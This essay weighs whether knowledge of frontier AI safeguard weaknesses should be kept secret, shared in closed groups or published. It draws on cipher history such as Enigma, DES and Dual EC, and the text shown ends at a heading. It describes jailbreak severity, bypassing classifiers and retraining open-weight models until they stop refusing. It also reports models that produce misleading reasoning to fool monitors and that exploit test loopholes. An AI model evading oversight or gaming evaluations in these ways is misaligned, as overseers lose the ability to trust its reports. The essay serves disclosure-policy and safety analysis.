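# Should knowledge of frontier AI model weaknesses be secret, restricted or published?

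## Model weaknesses and three ways to handle knowledge of them

Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software and answer expert questions in science, and some of their abilities would help a criminal as readily as an honest user. Developers therefore add safeguards, measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. People keep finding ways past these safeguards, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. Cryptologists, who make and break ciphers, have faced the same decision for centuries when they learn how a protective system fails.

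### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers can build safeguards into the model by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to decline dangerous requests. They can also add safeguards around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, logs that staff search for patterns of misuse, and rules about who gets access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with guidance from over 100 experts, describes these as two lines of defense. Developers increasingly combine them because each layer has weaknesses on its own.

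An important part of the outer line is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Deciding how much to block involves a trade-off, because a request to find a flaw in a piece of software may come from the person who has to fix it or from someone who wants to break in, and the wording can be identical. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets less harm through but blocks more requests from honest users. Fable 5's margin was much wider than that of any earlier model.

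A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as minor if it only reaches into the safety margin, where the answers are unlikely to hurt anyone. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models), compared the universal kind to a recipe. An attacker can reuse it throughout a long harmful project and keep getting accurate answers, which is much more serious than getting a single toxic reply to post on social media.

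The definition of "jailbreak" is itself disputed. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing sensitive topics such as explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, since a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. That definition leaves a company with fewer jailbreaks to admit to, which is a reason to be wary of it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. (Both men have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they also have a stake in the question.) It seems clearer to define the word broadly and grade severity separately.

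In a follow-up post, Anthropic published a draft scale that grades the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack requires, and how easily an attacker could get the technique. A public technique gets the full score on that last measure and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so the severity of a weakness depends partly on how people handle knowledge of it. Publicity can also lower the total score, as in Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a real software flaw. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

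All this assumes that the developer runs the model on machines it controls and can change the safeguards when it likes. That is not true of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, existing copies remain and the developer cannot make their owners install a fix. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight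 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers need to set the margin of safety differently for such models because most later remedies are unavailable.

No repair to an open-weight model will reach every copy, so a published attack stays useful for as long as people keep the copies. But someone who has a copy hardly needs a clever prompt. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially switch off external filters and can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Keeping a jailbreak of such a model secret therefore gives little protection, unless the same technique also works on a closed model. That seems possible, since Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

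A model weakness here means any reproducible flaw in a model or its safeguards that an attacker could use. Jailbreaks are one kind, and flaws in monitoring and evaluation are others. Some developers check a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, for signs of misleading behavior. Bengio and colleagues report that these checks can be unreliable, and that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. Evaluations may miss a dangerous ability before release because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Someone who finds a flaw in monitoring or evaluation faces the same choice as someone who finds a jailbreak, but the information is useful to different people. A government that relies on a developer's safety tests has good reason to want to know that the tests are faulty, even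 if an outside attacker could do little with that information.

### Four levels of knowledge

Asking whether a finding should be secret is too coarse, because a finding consists of several pieces of knowledge that come apart:

1. Existence and severity: a certain model has a weakness, and it is this serious.
2. General cause: why the safeguard fails, for instance because a classifier's training data held too few examples of one kind of request.
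3. Working method: the prompts or steps that reproduce the failure.
4. Harmful output: what the model produces once the safeguard has failed, such as attack code or instructions for a weapon.

A customer or a legislator can act on the first level alone. A researcher who wants to build better safeguards needs the cause, and usually the method too, to check that the finding is real and that a repair works. Hardly anyone needs the output except the few specialists who must judge whether it is accurate. A method loses much of its value once the developer has repaired the model, but instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous long after the jailbreak that produced them has stopped working.

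Knowledge at one level can sometimes be used to reach another. Anyone who has the method can produce the output, and a skilled attacker who learns the cause may be able to work out the method. Even attackers who learn only that a weakness exists know that it is worth searching for.

A weakness's existence and severity should be reported together, because knowing only that it exists can cause trouble. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic said the bypass had led the model to identify software flaws that several less capable models could also find. But the company was judging its own product, and the industry had no agreed severity scale for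 checking that judgment.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a reasonable period has passed. Two companies took a similar approach to weaknesses in ciphers, rather than in AI models. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings, and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

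### State secrecy, closed groups and open publication

Under state secrecy, a government holds the knowledge and the law protects it, usually through classification. Governments have long treated codebreaking this way. The cipher expert Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that it rose almost to the rank of a state science under Cardinal Richelieu in 17th-century France. A weakness reported to a government becomes a state secret only if the law then stops those who know of it from telling anyone else. Anthropic's commitment to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks, for example, is not state secrecy by itself.

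In a closed group, experts or firms share knowledge among themselves and require members, by custom or contract, to keep it secret. The usual contract is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids signers to reveal what they found or were told. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for example, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A bug bounty, a program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, also creates a closed group if all participants must sign an NDA.

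Open publication means releasing a finding to anyone, with enough detail for others to check it. Much of what appears online doesn't qualify because it lacks that detail. For example, a screenshot of a harmful answer shows that something went wrong, but nobody can test the claim without at least part of the method.

Coordinated disclosure lies between the closed group and open publication. The finder tells the responsible developer first and publishes after a fix or a set delay. Until the agreed delay, called the embargo, ends, only a small circle knows about the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite as a model the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among all the affected vendors, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. No single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. The UK's National Cyber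 Security Centre and UK AISI suggested that bug bounties for safeguard bypasses could help AI in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But if a contract lets the developer withhold consent to publication forever, the embargo never has to end, and the arrangement is a closed group even if its reporting procedure looks like coordinated disclosure.

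### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known argument about which secrets are worth relying on dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The article set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second, which became famous, was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, in which a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else counts as public knowledge. The key is the word or number that the correspondents agree on, and the system is the general procedure for using it to encrypt a text.

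Kerckhoffs based his argument on how many people must share a method. A few people who exchange letters for a while can use almost any ingenious scheme and change it when they please. An army's commanders have to share one method indefinitely, which in his day meant tables, code dictionaries or mechanical devices. If too many people hold these, he wrote, any engagement in which one of them takes part can compromise the system, even if every clerk and junior officer is honest. He would have condemned the French army's code dictionary of the time for that reason alone. Losing a dictionary harms everyone who relies on it, whereas losing a key exposes the messages sent with that key, and the correspondents can then agree on a new one.

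That remedy comes from Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, observe that people who quote the second requirement often forget the third. Petitcolas draws from the two together the general rule that any secret is a point where a system may break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but warned that an army would be wrong to count on it during the upheavals of a long campaign.

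Under the principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method. It does not require anyone to publish the method, let alone an attack on it. Kerckhoffs favored publishing both, but for additional reasons. He wanted a procedure that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could freely copy. He also denied that exposing the weakness of French ciphers made him a bad citizen, since foreign enemies might exploit that weakness all too easily, and he expected officers who had studied codebreaking to make fewer blunders. He cited a case from the Russo-Turkish war, when a dispatch in cipher reached the French war ministry on a Sunday while the official in charge of secret correspondence was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to read it without the key, and the officer succeeded within hours. It is a separate question whether any of this reasoning applies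 to AI models, which have no obvious counterpart to a changeable key.

Kerckhoffs reported an objection from some authorities that a military cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders in war soon lose their importance. He answered that a message from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him stays sensitive for much longer, and that an enemy who has solved one message can instantly read every later one in the same key. Findings about AI models also differ in how long they need to stay secret. A developer may be able to block a jailbreak of its own hosted model within weeks, but it can never repair every copy of an open-weight model, and no repair makes a set of weapon instructions harmless. Which findings, at which of the four levels, justify state secrecy, a closed group or open publication, and for how long?

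## Historical cases: ciphers and codebreaking as state secrets

Governments have kept cipher weaknesses secret since the Renaissance, and historians can now study some of these cases. The cases can show how secrecy worked, what its drawbacks were and how long it lasted, but not how often it works, because nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, call cryptology perhaps the only science whose practitioners, at least those who work for states, are usually reluctant to advertise their successes. Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that agencies normally reveal a secret only for the historical record, once it is clear that keeping it longer would bring them no benefit. The known cases are therefore mostly secrets that had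 lost their value or that outsiders had rediscovered, and many of the witnesses worked for the organizations they describe.

*Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) reports that Venice's Council of Ten ruled that a cryptologist who betrayed secrets could be put to death. During a treason trial in 1723, Britain's House of Lords declared it inconsistent with public safety to ask the government's decipherers anything that might reveal "the Art or Mystery of Decyphering." This protected the method but made it hard for the accused to challenge the decipherers' reading of the letters.

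Kahn gives practical reasons for such discretion. A government that reveals how it solved a message helps other countries strengthen their ciphers. Even revealing that it solved one may prompt them to change ciphers, so codebreakers guard the fact that a weakness exists almost as closely as the method of solving the cipher.

### Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine with rotors and a plugboard that operators set according to a secret key. Polish mathematicians had learned to read Enigma messages several years before the war, and Britain and the United States later built on their work. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, reported working on more than 100,000 non-naval messages in March 1944. Its staff solved the keys for over half of these, including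 62 percent of air force traffic and 30 percent of army traffic.

Kahn describes a conference in 1978 at which Allied codebreakers met the Germans they had outwitted. A British admiral said that reading U-boat orders had let him steer convoys around the submarines. An American officer recalled that the Seventh Army had repelled a German attack with few losses because it knew of the attack in advance. One of the Germans had repeatedly assured the head of the navy that its Enigma was safe. He asked why the Allies hadn't won the war sooner if they could read everything, and an American historian answered that they had won it sooner.

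All this depended on Germany continuing to use the Enigma machine. According to Finest Hour (2010), a journal about Winston Churchill, the British limited Enigma material to 31 people, and in September 1941 Churchill was still complaining that one summary had a "dangerously large circulation." But many more people knew part of the secret. *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified US National Security Agency (NSA) study by Meyer, puts the staff of the two main codebreaking centers at 13,000. Meyer adds that thousands of people in Britain, the United States and the war theaters knew that the Allies were reading high-level German signals. Only a handful knew which signals were being read, by what method and how quickly.

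German officials received several warnings that their messages were being read. In late 1939 they found deciphered German messages among captured Polish papers. They studied the machine again, found a weakness in how operators sent each message's setting, and corrected it in 1940. But they doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because that would have taken a special machine or a very long run on punch-card equipment. An Allied prisoner later told them that the British and Americans had a large "park" of such equipment, but nobody followed this up. In August 1943 an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. Little action followed, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, and Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that the Allies had read their messages until the British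 government announced it in 1974.

The German navy investigated the security of its ciphers and found no problems in October 1941, according to a bibliography by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies. *Search for Security*, an article on the navy's surviving investigations, concludes that the investigators used flawed methods and refused to take rather obvious signs seriously. They preferred to blame Allied agents, radar and location technology.

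Weierud and Zabell rule out a lack of talent, since some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers. But the country's six major cryptologic organizations cooperated little. Meyer gives examples. An army officer held on to the captured Polish papers, so Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the armed forces high command, never saw them. The navy apparently never heard of the Polish success. The high command did not learn of the agent's report from Washington because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted who could know what. In 1944 the navy finally assigned a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security, and within a few months he showed how to recover the key from 50 letters of known text. The navy then ordered new rotors, but too late. A rotor that would have made Enigma harder to break had been ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off deciding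 whether to produce it because they still considered the machine secure.

Allied secrecy was imperfect, and the Germans had suspicions. From 1943 they improved their ciphers, spread traffic over more keys and moved sensitive orders to landlines and couriers. Meyer thinks they suspected that someone was betraying the keys and so never made the simple changes that would have shut the Allies out. He also rejects the doctrine that any enemy knowledge of a codebreaking success will destroy it, since the Germans had such knowledge for over five years. He thinks the secret was fragile and that a few more interrogations might have exposed it.

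Enigma is good evidence for keeping a weakness secret when those who know about it want the other side to keep using the broken system, but someone who reports a jailbreak usually wants the system fixed. Germany's experience is more relevant to a developer that checks its own safeguards. Germany could hardly have asked the public to test a military cipher in wartime, but it could have pooled its evidence about Enigma's security and assigned someone like Frowein to test the cipher in 1940.

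### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ's best-known secret was a way to protect messages. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys, because a sender and a recipient had to share a secret key before they could communicate. The military asked Ellis for help in 1969, according to Singh (1999) in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. In January 1970 Ellis proved that secure communication without a shared secret was possible in principle, provided the recipient took part in the encryption. He called the idea non-secret encryption, and it is now known as public-key cryptography.

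Ellis's number theory was weak, by his own account, so he left the practical side to colleagues. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found the first workable method:

1. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends only their product, N = PQ.
2. The sender turns the message into a number M and sends back C = M^N mod N, the remainder when M^N is divided by N.
3. The recipient uses P and Q to recover M. An eavesdropper who has only N would first have to split it into its two primes, which is extremely hard when they are large.

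A couple of months later, Malcolm Williamson brought Ellis another scheme, and afterwards a simpler one for agreeing on a key. Two people start with a public number x and a public modulus q. One picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, while the other picks b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, modulo q, so both get x^(ab) mod q, which they can use as a key.

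GCHQ kept this work secret. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a key exchange almost identical to Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. According to a declassified NSA history, intelligence agencies had known the RSA technique for five years and still regarded it as secret. GCHQ did not publish its account until December 1997, shortly after Ellis's death. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

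Ellis argued that cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. By that reasoning, GCHQ gained nearly seven years by waiting, during which foreign governments did not get the idea from Britain. Those years may have been worth little. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that people adopted the academics' ciphers much more slowly than he had expected, and that the ciphers harmed intelligence less than he had feared.

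Because of the secrecy, people outside government had to wait for someone else to invent the same tools. MIT received 7,000 requests for the report on RSA, one of those tools, and by 2014 RSA protected most encrypted internet traffic. Under GCHQ's rule for releasing secrets, as Ellis states it, the only test is whether secrecy still benefits the agency, so the effect on outsiders doesn't count. For the 21 years after 1976, GCHQ was concealing little more than the fact that it had invented the tools first.

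This case is more about hiding a defense than hiding an attack. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer discovering a much better safeguard, or the general cause of a class of jailbreaks, and telling nobody.

### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

The strongest case for secrecy comes from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. The National Bureau of Standards asked industry for candidates in 1973 and again in 1974. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, it also asked the NSA to help evaluate them. IBM submitted a cipher that had grown out of work to protect a bank's cash machines.

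DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds of scrambling. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes each turn six bits into four. They are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, so without them simple algebra would break it. The government published the whole algorithm, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, but IBM and the NSA did not disclose the reasons for the S-boxes' design.

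Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reason. He had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, and by 1974 his team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of texts that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key with XOR (written ⊕), an operation that yields 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. For two texts a and b and a key k,

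(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

so the difference entering an S-box does not depend on the key. S-boxes also treat differences unevenly. For one input difference to the first S-box, only 8 of the 16 possible output differences can occur, and one of them results from 8 of the 32 possible pairs. An attacker who follows the likeliest differences through the rounds can work out bits of the key.

The IBM team could not remove this unevenness, but they could limit it. Under one design rule, no output difference could result from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, which capped its probability at 1/4. Other rules forced differences to spread to many S-boxes. If a difference passes through n S-boxes, the attacker's whole predicted pattern holds with probability at most about (1/4)^n, which quickly becomes tiny as n grows.

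After discussions with the NSA, the team decided not to publish the design rules, because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, weakening an American advantage. Outsiders didn't find the attack until around 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and a series of papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) showed how well the hidden precautions had worked. Its best attack on the full cipher needs 2^47 chosen texts, or about 140 trillion. In theory this is faster than trying every key, but Coppersmith considered it infeasible because the target's own machine would have to encrypt all the texts. Biham and Shamir also found that DES with random S-boxes was very easy to break, and that changing a single entry in the original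 S-boxes could weaken the cipher.

Banks and other DES users were thus protected for well over a decade against an attack they had never heard of. Because the repair came before the cipher went into use, nobody had to distribute a fix, and secrecy did not leave users exposed.

Designers who did not know the secret produced weaker algorithms. Biham and Shamir could break FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, with about 128 chosen texts. They could break a 16-round version of the cipher Khafre in about an hour on a personal computer, and the two-pass version of Snefru, a function Xerox had proposed for producing short fingerprints of data, in three minutes. Earlier publication would have warned these designers, but it would also have helped anyone attack the weaker ciphers already in use. No one outside the agencies knows how much intelligence the United States gained from the delay.

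Secrecy also made honest work look suspicious. Critics alleged that the unexplained S-boxes contained a trap door for the NSA. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), Dickie George, who had evaluated DES for the agency in the 1970s, denied this and said that the NSA had changed the S-boxes to make them stronger. Coppersmith instead credits the IBM team with the design and the NSA with technical advice. George also said that the agency had benefited greatly from outsiders' attempts to break DES.

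The critics were right to worry about the key. The NSA helped strengthen the S-boxes, but it also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could search all the 56-bit keys in about a day. In 1979 Inman publicly called the charge that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false." Outsiders could see that the key was short but could not tell that the S-boxes had been strengthened. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether his team had known of any stronger attack on DES, he declined to answer.

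### Dual EC

The NSA both breaks foreign ciphers and helps protect American communications, and its history of DES describes how these two jobs conflicted. The codebreakers were concerned that a good public standard might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of the US government and defense firms on a large scale, so it also had reason to want strong ciphers at home. The 56-bit key was a compromise between these aims.

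The balance appears to have tipped toward attack with Dual EC, a method for generating the unpredictable numbers from which ciphers make their keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can reconstruct the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, included Dual EC in a 2006 standard with the NSA's support. The method relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number relating them. With that number and a small sample of output, an eavesdropper could predict everything the generator produced next. Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anyone held the number.

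In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had planted a weakness in the standard. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and removed it from its recommendations the following year. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA issued an algorithm in the 2000s that was insecure against at least its own codebreakers, while also working to give the public secure communication systems.

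A back door of this kind is supposed to work only for the holder of the secret number. But in 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced one of Juniper's Dual EC points, in effect taking over a back door that was already there.

Dual EC differs from the other cases because its weakness was probably deliberate. But an organization that learns of an accidental flaw and has a use for it also has a reason to delay the repair, and outsiders cannot check its decision if the flaw is classified. The same concern about conflicts of interest applies to governments that stockpile software flaws and to any intelligence agency that helps test AI models.

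### How long the secrets lasted, and for whom

| Secret | Insiders knew by | Outsiders found or suspected it by | Insiders' public admission | Did defenders outside the state benefit from the secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Allies could read Enigma | Before 1939 | German officials had evidence from 1939 | 1974 | Not applicable: the defender was the enemy |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | No |
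| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | About 1990 | About 1992 | Users of DES did, designers of other ciphers did not |
| Suspected back door in Dual EC | 2006, if deliberate | 2007 | None | No, it put them at risk |

How long a secret is officially kept is a poor guide to how long it stays useful. GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography officially secret for almost 28 years, but outsiders had the central idea in under seven, and they matched Cocks's method about three and a half years after he devised it. Differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden from the public for about 16 years. The number of people searching may affect how long a secret lasts. Kahn attributes the ease of secrecy to governments' near monopoly on cryptology, and George thinks that DES itself did much to end that monopoly. But differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer than public-key cryptography, even though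 far more civilians were working on ciphers by the 1980s. Some ideas are probably also harder to find than others, and four cases are too few to separate the two effects.

Outside defenders gained from secrecy only in the case of DES, where the people who knew of the attack were also designing the cipher and could strengthen it before release. A developer that finds a weakness in its own unreleased or hosted model is in a roughly similar position, since it can fix the weakness without explaining the fix. An agency or researcher that doesn't control the model can protect the model's users only by telling someone who does.

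## Historical cases: knowledge kept by closed groups of experts

Before governments had codebreaking agencies with thousands of staff, a few families and their pupils held much of what European states knew about solving ciphers. Their work was a state secret, but family loyalty and custom probably protected it as much as the law did. Trades and companies have since kept their own designs private, and some of those designs failed publicly. The commercial cases resemble AI more than Enigma does, because the people at risk were ordinary customers who had no say in the secrecy.

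### Codebreaking families

In 1626, Antoine Rossignol deciphered a captured message from Réalmont, a Huguenot town under siege. The message showed that the defenders were short of ammunition. The besiegers sent it back with the solution, and the town surrendered. Cardinal Richelieu then hired Rossignol to break ciphers for the French crown, and his son and grandson later did the same work.

Antoine Rossignol and his son Bonaventure also devised the Great Cipher of Louis XIV, which used several hundred numbers, most of them standing for syllables rather than single letters. The cipher went out of use after the family's time, and eventually nobody in France could read it. Enciphered letters from Louis's reign remained unread in the archives until an army cryptanalyst, Étienne Bazeries, solved the cipher in the 1890s.

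In Britain the Oxford mathematician John Wallis taught deciphering to his grandson, William Blencowe, but refused when the philosopher Leibniz asked him to teach it to others. Blencowe died in 1712. The government replaced him with another Oxford scholar, John Keill, who proved bad at it, and in 1716 it appointed a young clergyman named Edward Willes. Willes was one of the decipherers whom the House of Lords shielded from questions at the treason trial of 1723.

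Willes was well rewarded for the work. His gravestone, which Westminster Abbey's *Willes family* transcribes, lists his posts as prebendary of the abbey, dean of Lincoln, and bishop of St David's and then of Bath and Wells. Church posts were a convenient reward because nobody had to explain them in the accounts of a secret office. The department that opened and deciphered letters also drew on secret service funds and did not appear in the Post Office's books, according to 1723 Constitutions' *The Secret Dept. of the Post Office*. Willes brought his sons into the work, and one of them, Francis, became Official Decipherer and a knight. If a member of such a family had revealed secrets, he would have put his relatives' positions at risk as well as his own.

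Other courts relied more on apprenticeship. The emperor's secret chancery in Vienna recruited young men who knew languages and some mathematics, taught them to make ciphers before they tried to break them, and paid bonuses for each cipher solved.

These arrangements kept secrets well but depended on very few people. In 1844 the discovery that the Post Office had been opening the letters of Giuseppe Mazzini, an Italian exile, caused a scandal, and the government closed the deciphering office. The family's papers survive in the British Library, and the official and family series listed in The National Archives' *Willes, Sir Francis, (1735-1827), Knight Official Decipherer* ends that year. But the skill of deciphering was lost, and when war came in 1914 the Admiralty had to recruit schoolmasters from its naval colleges who had never broken a code.

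### The lock dispute of 1851

Unlike ciphers, which few people outside government had reason to study, locks were sold to anyone. Two London firms, Bramah and Chubb, sold locks that the public thought nobody could pick. For decades Bramah displayed one in its shop window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to open it. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) describes how Alfred Hobbs, who came to the Great Exhibition of 1851 to represent an American lockmaker, opened both firms' locks. Chubb's took him under half an hour, in front of an audience, and Bramah's took 51 hours spread over 16 days.

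Chubb disputed Hobbs's result, and Bramah pointed out that no burglar would get 16 days of undisturbed access. Hobbs's technique seems to have been new to British locksmiths, although someone had apparently tried it on a Bramah lock in 1817. That attempt failed after a week, and nobody else took up Bramah's challenge until Hobbs. After he succeeded, several observers still considered the lock secure for practical purposes.

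It was mostly journalists who worried that the publicity would help thieves. The Times feared that a taste for lock-picking would spread among the wrong people, and some reporters deliberately left out how Hobbs had done it. Others had no such scruples, and the Illustrated London News printed pictures of his tools. A famous reply appeared in 1853 in the *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, by Hobbs and George Dodd, with Charles Tomlinson as editor. It holds that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and know more about picking locks than any book could teach them. If a lock is weak, honest owners need to hear of it, because dishonest people will probably be the first to use the knowledge. (Hobbs was also in the business of selling locks, so he gained from any doubt about his rivals' products.)

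Churchill's evidence supports this argument's conclusion better than its reasoning. George Price, a safe-maker, made many inquiries in the 1850s and could not find one thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later he examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two had involved lock-picking. So burglars do not seem to have known Hobbs's technique already, or to have learned it from the newspapers. They had easier ways in, such as copying the keys to the Chubb locks, as thieves did in the great railway bullion robbery of 1855. The locks are therefore a poor guide to cases where the published weakness is the easiest way in.

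Manufacturers responded by adding guards over the keyhole and false notches to hinder the new technique. Patent applications for locks rose, though a change in patent law in 1852 also encouraged them. Chubb's sales roughly doubled over the decade despite its public defeat. But the contests had tested only the lock, and makers neglected the rest of the safe. In 1865 a gang in Cornhill, in the City of London, ignored the lock of a jeweler's safe, hammered wedges into the frame and wrenched off the door.

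### Three secret ciphers

Electronic locks and radios depend on ciphers for much of their security, as the locks of Hobbs's rivals depended on levers and bolts. Many manufacturers in the 1990s kept their ciphers secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. Three of these ciphers were later publicly shown to be insecure. One was used in the MIFARE Classic, a contactless chip for travel cards and building passes. Another was used in Megamos Crypto, a car-key chip that works with an immobilizer, which stops the engine from starting unless the right key is present. The third, TEA1, is one of the ciphers in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces and other users have adopted in more than 100 countries.

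| | MIFARE Classic | Megamos Crypto | TETRA's TEA1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | About 1994 | Mid-1990s | 1996–97 |
| Time before outsiders published the flaw | About 14 years | About 20 years | About 26 years |
| Flaw in general terms | Short key, predictable random numbers | Cipher much weaker than its key length suggests; some poor keys and settings | Key deliberately cut to 32 bits |
| Legal response | Dutch court refused to block the paper | English court blocked the paper for two years | No court case; contracts bound those with official access |
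| Repair | New cards | Better settings for some attacks, a new cipher for the rest | Change of cipher or an extra layer of encryption |

#### MIFARE Classic

Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen announced in March 2008 that they had broken the card's security, and planned to publish a full analysis that October. NXP, the manufacturer, asked a court in Arnhem to stop them. The company argued that the article would make it easy for criminals to break into security systems and travel for free, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. An NXP director told a news agency that the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning of the chip, and regretted that the article would appear before it could take extra precautions, DutchNews.nl's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reports.

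The court weighed these risks against freedom of expression, which in its view covers scientific work, and against society's interest in hearing about serious flaws, and it refused the ban. The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008) reports that, in the court's view, NXP's losses would come from making and selling a faulty chip rather than from the article. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't settle whether publication would harm the people using the cards. The judge also found that the researchers had been careful in how they informed NXP, which helped their case.

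Operators could not change the cipher on cards that passengers already had, so those that wanted a full repair had to issue different cards, and often install new readers, as London eventually did with its Oyster card.

#### Megamos Crypto

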